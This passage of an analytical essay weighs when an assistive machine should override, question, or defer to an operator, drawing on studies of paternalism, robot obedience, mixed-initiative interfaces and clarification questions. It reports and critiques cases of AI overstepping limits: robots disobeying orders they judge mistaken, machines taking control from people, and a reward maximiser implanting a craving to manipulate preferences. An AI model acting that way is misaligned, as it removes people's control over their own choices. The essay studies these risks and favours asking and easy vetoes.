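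The claim that the machine can know about the failure is harder to defend, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of aims and errors. The machine has to rely on assumptions to choose among them. People who restrict one another's choices also rely on assumptions, and *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) tested where those assumptions come from.

In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as "choice architects", who decided which options a stranger would have. Each option combined a payment that day with another in six months, and taking more at once meant getting less in total. One menu contained these three:

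- nothing today and €15 in six months;
- €3 today and €10 in six months;
- €5 today and €1 in six months.

The architects could remove options as long as they left at least one. They could also keep every option and send advice, so they didn't have to remove anything just to express an opinion. Their pay did not depend on these decisions. The stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare the stranger any effort or temptation.

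The architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. In the main version of the task, 38.3% of them never removed anything. When architects restricted the choice, they said in 65% of cases that this made the stranger better off, and in about 26% that it made the stranger worse off.

Two variations suggest that the architects were not mainly correcting errors. Economists often blame impatience on the lure of immediate money, so Ambuehl and colleagues removed that lure by delaying every payment by a week. The architects then chose more patiently for themselves and expected strangers to do so too. If they had been protecting strangers from the lure, they should have restricted strangers' choices less once it was gone. They restricted them slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance.

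The other variation removed any reason to disapprove of what strangers wanted. Each option paid both euros and an experimental currency, and only the stranger knew the exchange rate. The architects restricted the choice and called the restriction helpful in 11.7% of rounds, compared with 26.0% in the main version.

Architects who chose patiently for themselves also demanded more patience from strangers. Ambuehl and colleagues call this "ideals-projective" paternalism, because people act as if their own ideals apply to others. They contrast it with removing options that people wish they could resist themselves. If that had been the motive, the least patient architects would have been the strictest.

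The architects also wrongly assumed that strangers would tend to choose as they did. Patient architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, yet both groups expected their limits to affect about the same number of strangers. Their views on real policies showed a similar pattern, with lighter drinkers more likely to support higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

They did take some account of what strangers said about themselves. The largest immediate payment they allowed was on average 31 cents lower for strangers who said they were impatient and often regretted their decisions than for those who said they were happy being impatient. The experiment involved small sums and only one kind of choice, so projection could be weaker where people know more about each other or have more at stake.

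Although a learner has no tastes of its own, its prior can reflect its designers' tastes in much the same way, because they choose what it measures and the probability it assigns to each kind of error. A designer who always takes the fastest route may find it obvious that operators want speed and set the prior to favour error as the explanation for a slower route, while a designer who likes parks might set it to favour preference.

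Assuming that all operators share one reward function is similar to the architects' belief that others would choose as they did, except that the standard comes from the majority instead of one person.

The comparison has limits, because designers can survey operators and set the prior from their answers, and a prior that is right about 95 people in 100 is not a projection of anyone's taste. Designers can also write the prior down for others to criticise. But more than a third of the architects left every option open, and some explained that they had a strong opinion but would not dictate anyone's choice. A machine that maximises expected reward won't hold back in this way unless it is designed to.

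### When a disobedient robot does better

Once the machine has made its best estimate of what Mara wants, it could act on that estimate or do as she says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares these two options in a mathematical model.

In each round, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows the weights in the reward function, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. The person is noisily rational, so some orders are poor ones. Each round is independent of the last, which means the robot gains nothing by experimenting. Two quantities describe how it behaves:

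obedience = probability that the robot's action is the one the person ordered

autonomy advantage = average of [R(robot's action) − R(person's order)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The proof that the best robot never does worse than an obedient one is short:

1. After each order, the robot calculates the expected reward of every action, given everything the person has ordered so far.
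2. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.
3. The order is one of the available actions, so the robot's choice has an expected reward at least as high as the order's.

The advantage stays at zero only if the best robot always obeys, and it always obeys only if the person never gives a poor order. If the person errs and the robot's prior assigns some probability to the true weights, the robot eventually learns those weights. Its advantage then approaches the full value lost to the person's errors, and its obedience falls to the share of orders that were right.

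"Expected" here means averaged over the people the robot thinks it might be serving, so the proof doesn't guarantee a good result for Mara if she is one of the 5 in 100 who like the park.

Learning the true weights would eventually protect people with rare preferences, but the result assumes that errors are random. If Mara has misjudged the square, her rare orders to cross it are her good ones. A robot that has learned from her other orders that she likes the park will disobey them.

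Milli and colleagues also ask what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. A robot can infer the weights by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior and picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. A wrong β then only rescales the weights, so it doesn't change what the robot does. But it can change what the theoretically best robot does, because that robot combines the orders with a prior, and β determines how much the orders count.

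The maximum-likelihood robot also follows a new person's first order whenever at least one set of weights would make that order the best action. A robot with a prior may not follow such an order.

Missing features are more dangerous than a wrong β, because there may be no weights that make an order the best choice. Suppose the cart can travel at 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, and speed is the only feature the robot considers. A positive weight makes 3 the best speed and a negative weight makes 1 the best. Mara might order 2 because it is quick enough and doesn't frighten people in the square, but no weight makes 2 better than both of the others, so the robot never obeys that order.

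In simulations with ten possible actions per round, Milli and colleagues gave the robot too few or too many features. A robot missing features that mattered obeyed less than it should have and could end up doing worse than one that always obeyed. With irrelevant features added, the robot obeyed more than it needed to, but it eventually reached the full advantage over one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards too many features. Bobu and colleagues caution that extra features can hide a missing aim, which is a reason not to rely on this approach alone.

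A robot can also test itself for missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one checks whether it would have obeyed had that order been its first. If it often would not have, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots that made this check did better when features were missing and no worse otherwise.

This check would help Mara if her robot considered only travel time and assumed that shorter trips were better. The robot couldn't explain about nine of her first ten orders, so it would leave her in control. But a machine that allows for false beliefs can explain every order for the park by assuming that she misjudges the square, so none of her orders signal that it might be wrong about her. A better model of human error can therefore make a machine less likely to detect that it has misunderstood someone.

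Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their proofs and simulations of people support the claim that intervening serves people better when the machine's model is right, and show how easily that claim fails when the model leaves something out.

### What taking control costs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe what they call the darker side of the argument for disobedient robots. They want a definition of override that separates manipulation from legitimate influence, such as a manipulative advertisement from an informative one. In their model, a machine can leave a person alone, or it can change the person into someone who maximises a reward function of the machine's choosing. Each action a that the machine could take has a regret:

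regret(a) = highest reward any of the machine's actions would lead to − reward that a leads to

The person's real reward function determines both amounts. An action overrides the person if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. A mild example is an advertisement that makes people buy things they have no use for, and an extreme one is forced brain surgery that changes what someone pursues.

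The definition oddly implies that a machine can override someone by leaving her alone. Suppose Mara has misjudged the square, and the machine can either let her steer or make her cross it every time. If it lets her steer, she loses an average of 1.8 minutes per trip, so the regret is 1.8. If it takes over, the regret is zero. So if we count 1.8 minutes as high regret, the machine overrides Mara when it lets her steer, but not when it takes over.

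Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They say their model has no natural default, so failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as an override. They conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

Even a perfectly rational person may not be safe. Suppose someone can earn at most 0.30 per step, on a scale that goes up to 1. The machine could give them a craving that is very easy to satisfy, so that they earn 1 by the craving's standard and 0.295 by their original one. Suppose the machine sees a 1% chance that the craving, once it exists, would count as what the person really wants. The expected reward from creating it is then

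0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.295 ≈ 0.302

This is slightly more than 0.30, so a machine that maximises expected reward would create the craving.

Most people would say that something has gone wrong here, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination or mental integrity. It includes a variable that records whether the machine has changed the person, but the person's real reward function ignores it. In the formalism, the person can therefore object only to the results of losing control, not to the loss itself.

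We could repair this by making the reward function depend on who makes the decision. If Mara values choosing her own route at c minutes per trip, taking over helps her only when she has misjudged the square and c is less than 1.8. This treats autonomy as one good among others, which some consequentialists accept.

Kantians think no saving of time could justify taking a decision away from an adult, however mistaken the decision is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, doing so treats the person merely as a means to their own good.

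The repair is also difficult in practice, because the machine would have to infer c from what Mara does and could make the same kind of mistake again. If she keeps switching the assistance off, it could be because she values being in charge or because she overestimates how well she steers.

Evidence from assistive devices doesn't settle how much control people want. The ratings from the robot-arm and Lunar Lander experiments conflict, and people who feel less in control don't necessarily want less help. Someone who can't lift a cup unaided may gladly accept feeling less in control. Such ratings don't show how much performance people would give up to keep control.

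Interventions can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain at first. It argues that preferences form partly through interaction with tools, and that even asking people about their preferences is an intervention. If the machine crosses the square every day, Mara may get used to it and stop missing the trees. The machine could then treat her satisfaction as proof that it had been right, just as a company might conclude from its sales that people had always wanted the product.

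The premise that intervening has no downside of its own is therefore the weakest of the four. Prior consent can remove much of the problem. For example, Mara might agree in advance that the machine may finish her turns but not change her routes. Under Dworkin's definition, finishing a turn would then not be paternalistic.

Contractualists extend this idea to hypothetical consent and allow interventions that people would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. This is riskier for a machine, because it has to infer what Mara would agree to from the same behaviour it may have misread.

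### What leaving errors alone costs

Always obeying people harms some of them too. Milli and colleagues show that a robot can eventually improve on obedience more for people who give worse orders, so those who most need help lose the most from strict obedience. The robot also takes longer to learn what these people want, because their orders are less reliable evidence of it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual control by accident.

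We can estimate the cost for 100 operators who drive like Mara, of whom 95 have misjudged the square and 5 value the park at 4 minutes. Each makes one trip, and the figures show the average change in minutes, by the operators' own standards, compared with leaving everyone alone:

| What the machine does | 95 who misjudged the square | 5 who like the park | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
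| Sends everyone across the square | +171 | −9 | +162 |
| Tells everyone the crossing time | +152 | 0 | +152 |

Knowing the crossing time cuts the mistaken operators' average loss from 1.8 minutes per trip to 0.2. Operators who like the park lose 0.2 minutes per trip through their own slips, but they lose 2 minutes if the machine takes over.

Doing nothing therefore wastes a lot of time. But telling people the crossing time achieves about 94% of the net gain from overriding them, and makes nobody worse off. If a fifth of the mistaken operators didn't believe the message, telling them would still achieve about three quarters of that net gain. Giving even a small value to choosing one's own route would make telling people better than overriding them. If the loss of control from each override is as bad for an operator as losing 0.2 minutes, sending everyone across the square gains only 142 minutes.

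Giving someone information is a poor substitute for intervening when they can't use it, like an operator who keeps missing the turn, or when there is no time to give it. Someone who sees a visitor to Britain step in front of a car should pull them back first and explain afterwards. This delays the visitor by a second or two if they had seen the car and would have been safe, and it may save their life if they had looked the wrong way. For the same reason, a machine could stop Mara's cart at the edge of the fountain, then let her continue if she meant to go there. But when she chooses her route each day, there is plenty of time to give her the machine's information, so urgency doesn't justify taking over.

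## When to ask instead of correcting

If the machine has time to tell Mara how long the crossing takes, it also has time to ask her which way she wants to go. But every question takes some of her attention, so the machine's designers need a rule for when asking is worthwhile.

### Three options and two thresholds

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes such a rule for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut used the wording of a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

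The rule gives each option one value for when the user wants the help and another for when they don't. It weights each value by the probability of that case and chooses the option with the highest average.

To apply this to Mara, let p be the probability that she is mistaken about the square, and suppose that she will go by the park on her next trip if the machine leaves her alone. Sending her across the square saves her 2 minutes if she is mistaken and costs her L minutes if she prefers the park. A question costs her half a minute. Assume for now that she answers correctly and the machine does as she says. Compared with leaving her alone,

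value of correcting = 2p − L × (1 − p)

value of asking = 2p − 0.5

Asking is better than leaving her alone when p is above 0.25. Correcting is better than asking when L × (1 − p) is less than 0.5, that is, when p is above 1 − 0.5/L.

If Mara prefers the park, the square is 2 minutes worse for her, and she may also mind being overridden. If she minds that as much as losing 8 minutes, L is 10, and the machine should ask whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.95. It should correct her only above 0.95. If she doesn't mind being overridden, L is 2 and the upper limit falls to 0.75. With L at 10, the average values in minutes are:

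| Probability that she is mistaken | Leave her alone | Ask | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 | −8.80 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.76 |

A machine that couldn't ask would correct her whenever p was above L/(2 + L), which is 0.83 when L is 10. Being able to ask therefore prevents some overrides and helps some mistaken people whom the machine would otherwise have left alone.

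The calculation assumes that only people with a real preference mind being overridden. If mistaken people minded just as much, correcting them would save 2 minutes and lose 8, so the machine should never do it.

People also give wrong answers. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, whether or not the person is mistaken, and p is 0.9. The machine then corrects 90% of the mistaken people and overrides 10% of those with a preference, so asking is worth

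0.9 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.02

Correcting without asking is still worth only 0.80. But the range where asking is best narrows to about 0.54–0.92, because an unreliable answer is worth less when the machine already has good evidence.

The range becomes much wider if one answer applies to many trips. If Mara's answer holds for ten trips, the question takes 0.05 minutes per trip, and asking is best whenever p is between 0.025 and 0.995. The designers' original odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a p of 0.95. At that probability, with L at 10, asking and correcting are equally good for a single trip, but asking is clearly better for a daily route.

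Horvitz notes that the thresholds should change with the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and a lack of help does more harm when they are in a hurry. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves. Mara could similarly tell her machine never to change her route without asking.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. LookOut's designers trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it could learn more by watching which messages led users to open the calendar. Mara's trips provide no such labels. If the machine's designers wrongly set p at 0.99, this overconfidence will make it override her on a single trip without asking the question that could have exposed the mistake.

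### What a question is worth

More recent work describes the benefit of asking as the value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the machine's next action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a more general threshold rule. For Mara, a correct answer is worth the smaller of 2p and L × (1 − p), before we subtract what the machine loses by asking. The machine would lose 2p by leaving every mistaken person alone, and L × (1 − p) by overriding everyone with a preference.

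With L at 10, this value reaches its maximum of 1.67 minutes when p is 0.83. The machine is most uncertain when p is 0.5, but an answer is worth only 1 minute there because leaving her alone is a fairly safe choice. A machine that asks whenever it is most uncertain will therefore ask at the wrong times. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide whether to ask each other questions in a similar way, and that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

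*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on this principle. A language model proposes several things the user might want, simulates the answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better the assistant would do after each answer. The assistant asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

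The new assistant was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the hidden ones. A model trained specifically to ask questions about these tasks satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The new assistant also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked.

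In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, general-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort. They seem to have used it to improve their answers without checking whether they had understood the request. But other language models played the users in all these tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users and their idiosyncrasies to future work.

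How researchers penalise questions can also favour overriding people. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot that assists people by

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Suppose 90% of operators who drive like Mara are mistaken. A machine that overrides all of them without asking is right 90% of the time and scores 0.9. A machine that asks before every trip is always right but scores only 0.5. Needless questions lower the score, but overriding a preference lowers it no more than failing to correct an error does. If the second machine asks once every ten trips and remembers the answer, it scores 0.91, slightly more than the first.

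### Asking about what a person may have neglected

A machine also has to decide what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu, addresses this problem where people teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Someone may keep the cup upright in every demonstration but vary its distance from a laptop. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

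The method gives each feature i its own weight θ and its own rationality parameter β:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ β_i × θ_i × feature_i)

The demonstrations depend only on the product of β_i and θ_i. If the person is indifferent to the laptop, θ_i is zero, and if the person isn't paying attention to it, β_i is zero. The product is zero in both cases, so the demonstrations look the same.

The robot looks for features that might have this problem by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. A feature should vary less when people are trying to control it than when they are ignoring it. But some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulated demonstrators who cared about different sets of features to estimate how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features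 that best explains the observed variation.

Next, it reports that it is uncertain how to handle the feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations that focus on it. It then combines the two sets, using the new demonstrations for the features they focus on and the original ones for everything else.

In simulations, each demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two of four features, then up to five more in response to questions. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, the robot learned the true reward better than robots that asked about random features, and almost as well as a robot that already knew which feature had been neglected. With two neglected features, it still had an advantage, but its size depended on which two. Neglecting the cup's height above the table did little harm, because demonstrations that served the other aims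 often kept the cup low too.

The researchers then tested three ways of asking with 12 people and a real robot arm. Reward was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table shows how it changed after the new demonstrations:

| How the robot asked | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| It first showed how it would move | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
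| It named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better rewards than the other two methods (p < .001). The differences in workload and preference could be due to chance. People who saw the robot's planned movement often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted all the demonstrations for the named feature equally, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as with the other two methods. When all three methods used the special weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. The question was still useful because it gave the robot a reason to assume that people were attending to the named feature, which it would otherwise have had to guess.

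People also interpreted the question in opposite ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the cup as far away as possible. Others brought it closer than before to show a safe working distance. The robot could avoid this by asking whether the person wants the cup further away, wants it closer, or doesn't mind.

The study didn't test whether a question can distinguish indifference from inattention. The researchers told all participants to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from people and electronics, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent. They acknowledge that the robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting more demonstrations. That would be more neutral than a request to focus on the laptop.

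Variation between demonstrations also wouldn't lead the robot to ask Mara anything, because she takes the same route on nine trips out of ten and so appears to be paying attention to it. The method can detect an aim that a person pursues inconsistently, but it can't distinguish a consistent false belief from a consistent preference, because both produce little variation.

### How a filter can exclude unusual concerns

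People ignore most of the objects on a table, so many irrelevant features will vary widely. To avoid asking about all of them, the robot first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to decide which features are relevant. Following its prompt, the model judges whether "a typical human" would consider a feature necessary for the task. It may include the feature only if people would expect ignoring it to often cause a clearly bad outcome. If this is unclear, it must leave the feature out. The robot doesn't check how much the excluded features vary, so it never asks about them.

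This filter reduces the number of possible sets of neglected features the robot has to compare, from 256 with eight features to 16 with four. In the simulations, the language model removed an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker from consideration, and the robot performed as well as or better than robots that chose features at random. But the researchers had programmed the simulated people not to care about these objects, so removing them could not have made the robot overlook something the people cared about.

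A person might want the robot to keep the coffee away from the apple because they are about to eat the apple. Few people would consider this necessary for carrying a cup, so the filter, which is based on what a typical person cares about, would probably exclude it. The filter is likely to exclude other idiosyncratic preferences too, even when the robot can measure the relevant feature. This differs from the missing features discussed earlier, which the robot could not measure.

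If someone keeps the cup the same distance from the apple in every demonstration, that suggests the apple matters to them. The robot measures this variation, so its designers could check for such consistency before applying the filter, and ask about any supposedly irrelevant feature that varies much less than expected. When deciding what to exclude, they could also consider how serious a mistake would be. A feature that only 2% of people care about may still be worth a question if ignoring it would seriously harm them.

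### Asking people to choose between two movements

Someone who had trouble controlling the robot will find it hard to give another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. Someone who can't hold a cup level with a joystick can still say that they want it level, so poor control doesn't affect their answer.

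The robot starts with what it learned from the original demonstrations, then changes its beliefs about three kinds of features:

- it keeps what it learned about features that the person seemed to attend to;
- it discards what it learned about neglected features, so that the answers will determine their weights;
- it assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero.

The robot then asks about the pair of movements for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Because most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, it mainly asks about those. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

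In simulations, changing the robot's beliefs in this way improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method of choosing questions. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions. When only one feature had been neglected, adding an instruction to focus on it helped at first, but performance later declined. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others.

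Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Changing the robot's starting beliefs and naming the feature both significantly improved the reward (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions didn't differ significantly. One person was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them.

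Participants reported much less physical effort than the people in the earlier study who had guided the arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a 100-point scale). Their overall workload was not significantly lower, so choosing between movements probably reduces mainly physical effort.

This method could be even more likely than the earlier one to miss an unusual concern. It discards what the demonstrations suggested about supposedly irrelevant features because it assumes any pattern there is a coincidence. If the robot asks the person to focus on one feature, it also interprets her answer as though only that feature mattered to her. Suppose the robot asks about the distance to her body. One movement passes close to her but avoids the apple, and the other avoids her but passes close to the apple. If she chooses the first to protect the apple, the robot will infer that she likes hot coffee near her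 body.

Merker and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in classifying the features carry over into the robot's beliefs. Their study with people didn't test this, because they gave the robot the correct classification every time. A "neither" option, or a space for the person to explain the choice, would give the robot some chance of discovering the apple.

### Showing the inference and allowing a veto

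A machine can also show its inference and let the person object, which avoids interrupting people when the inference is right. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 people who used a controller to move a robot arm. The robot inferred which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In some conditions it also showed or announced its inference, either naming only the most likely object or giving its confidence in several.

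With every kind of feedback, the robot had inferred the right goal for more of the time and changed its inference less often. The researchers didn't change how the robot made inferences, so people must have adjusted their inputs when they could see what it had inferred. Showing the robot's confidence in each object gave no consistent further benefit. In a cluttered sorting task, 48% of people preferred a display with only the most likely object, and 16% preferred the full display. In a simpler shelving task, 52% preferred the full display.

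Compared with no feedback, only the simple display significantly increased trust, and only in the sorting task. This may be reasonable, since a display that reveals a robot's mistakes should sometimes make people trust it less.

A display that shows only the destination may not be enough for Mara. If it shows that the cart is going across the square, she can see that the machine has changed her route, but not why. If it shows "Square: 4 minutes. I assumed you wanted the fastest route", she can correct the assumption as well as the route.

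A robot can also show what it has inferred by how it moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* tested the exaggerated movements it designed for this purpose with 20 people, in a simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each attempt, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about what the robot had understood. With ordinary help, they said the robot understood their intention in 38% of attempts and correctly identified its inferred target in 54%. With exaggerated movements, both figures rose to between 96% and 99%.

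Fifteen other people tried the method on a real robot arm. They used 27% less effort on the controls, but the task took 12% longer. Clearer movements aren't always better, since some people in the simulation found the strongest exaggeration too assertive.

The researchers didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that its mistake could become harder to ignore. Their rule for sharing control suggests another problem. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its inferred target, the person's share of control falls from 60% to 20%. Someone who steers at full speed in exactly the opposite direction would then have a combined speed of

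0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

The arm would keep moving towards the wrong target at 60% of full speed until the person's inputs made the robot less confident. If the person let go of the controller in frustration, the robot would take over completely. People can therefore see the mistake and still have trouble stopping it.

An easy veto lets a user stop the machine with one action, whatever it has inferred. Horvitz recommends making automated services quick to end and designing them to limit the harm from wrong guesses. His scheduling program, LookOut, withdrew its question and disappeared if the user didn't answer. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

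We can compare a veto with a question by supposing that Mara's screen announces a trip across the square and offers a button to cancel it. Reading the notice costs 0.1 minutes and pressing the button costs 0.5. With p at 0.9 and L at 10, and if everyone with a preference presses the button, the notice is worth

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.65

Asking is worth 1.30, which is less than the notice, because mistaken people have to answer the question. But each person with a preference who misses the notice loses 10 minutes instead of 0.5, so asking is better if more than about 37% of them miss it. The notice also has to give the crossing time, or people who think the square is slow will cancel the correction that would have helped them.

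Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their tests on ambiguous questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards, the assistant asked less and needed fewer clarifications in total, because answering and then being corrected often worked as well as asking first. This approach suits a draft answer, which the assistant can rewrite, but not a mistake that can't be undone, such as spilled coffee. In Mara's case, it would work only if she could cancel before the cart reached the square.

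### When asking fails

People can attend to only so many questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several AI systems, each of which may need information to finish a task. The model assigns separate penalties for interrupting the person, for answering and for waiting. A system can ask, search existing records or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it finds the information before the person replies, it can withdraw the question.

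One paper proves that no rule that considers each task separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18–31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

If Mara supervises six carts, the burden of a question about one route is therefore greater than the half minute she spends on it. With L at 10, a question about a single trip isn't worth asking if its burden exceeds 1.67 minutes, however uncertain the machine is. Saving her answers would help, but Wang and colleagues assume that answers and successful searches are always correct. If a machine searches Mara's old trips to find out why she goes by the park, it will find the same ambiguous behaviour that made the question necessary.

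The wording can also lead people to give the answer the machine expects. Suppose it asks Mara, "The square is faster, so shall I take it?" Some people who like the park may agree because they think their employer wants them to. With p at 0.9 and L at 10, assume that every mistaken person answers correctly but half of those with a preference give way. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.80

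This is no better than correcting everyone without asking, and it may be worse in practice, because the machine now has a record of people agreeing to be overridden. A more neutral question would list both travel times and ask which way she wants to go. It would also help mistaken people more than asking whether they have made a mistake, since they don't know that their belief is false.

When there is no time for an answer, the machine has to either correct the person or leave them alone, so the threshold returns to L/(2 + L). With L at 10, it should correct Mara only if p is above 0.83. The same threshold applies when she doesn't reply, unless her silence is evidence of what she wants. Designers can reduce the problem by asking in advance about situations likely to be urgent.

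A more serious problem arises when the machine doesn't include the person's actual preference among its possibilities. If its designers assume that operators care only about time, the machine sets p at 1. The value of an answer, L × (1 − p), is then zero, so the machine never asks. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model proposed possible intentions in ordinary language, which allows a wider range than a fixed list of features. But the assistant still considered only a few at a time, and people with unusual aims may want something the model doesn't propose.

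Designers could reserve some probability for preferences they haven't thought of. If they reserve 3% and L is 10, overriding Mara has an expected loss of 0.3 minutes per trip. A question that takes half a minute would then be worth asking if the answer applied to at least two trips. The question should also let her answer in her own words, because a list of reasons written by the same designers would probably leave out her friend's coffee stall.
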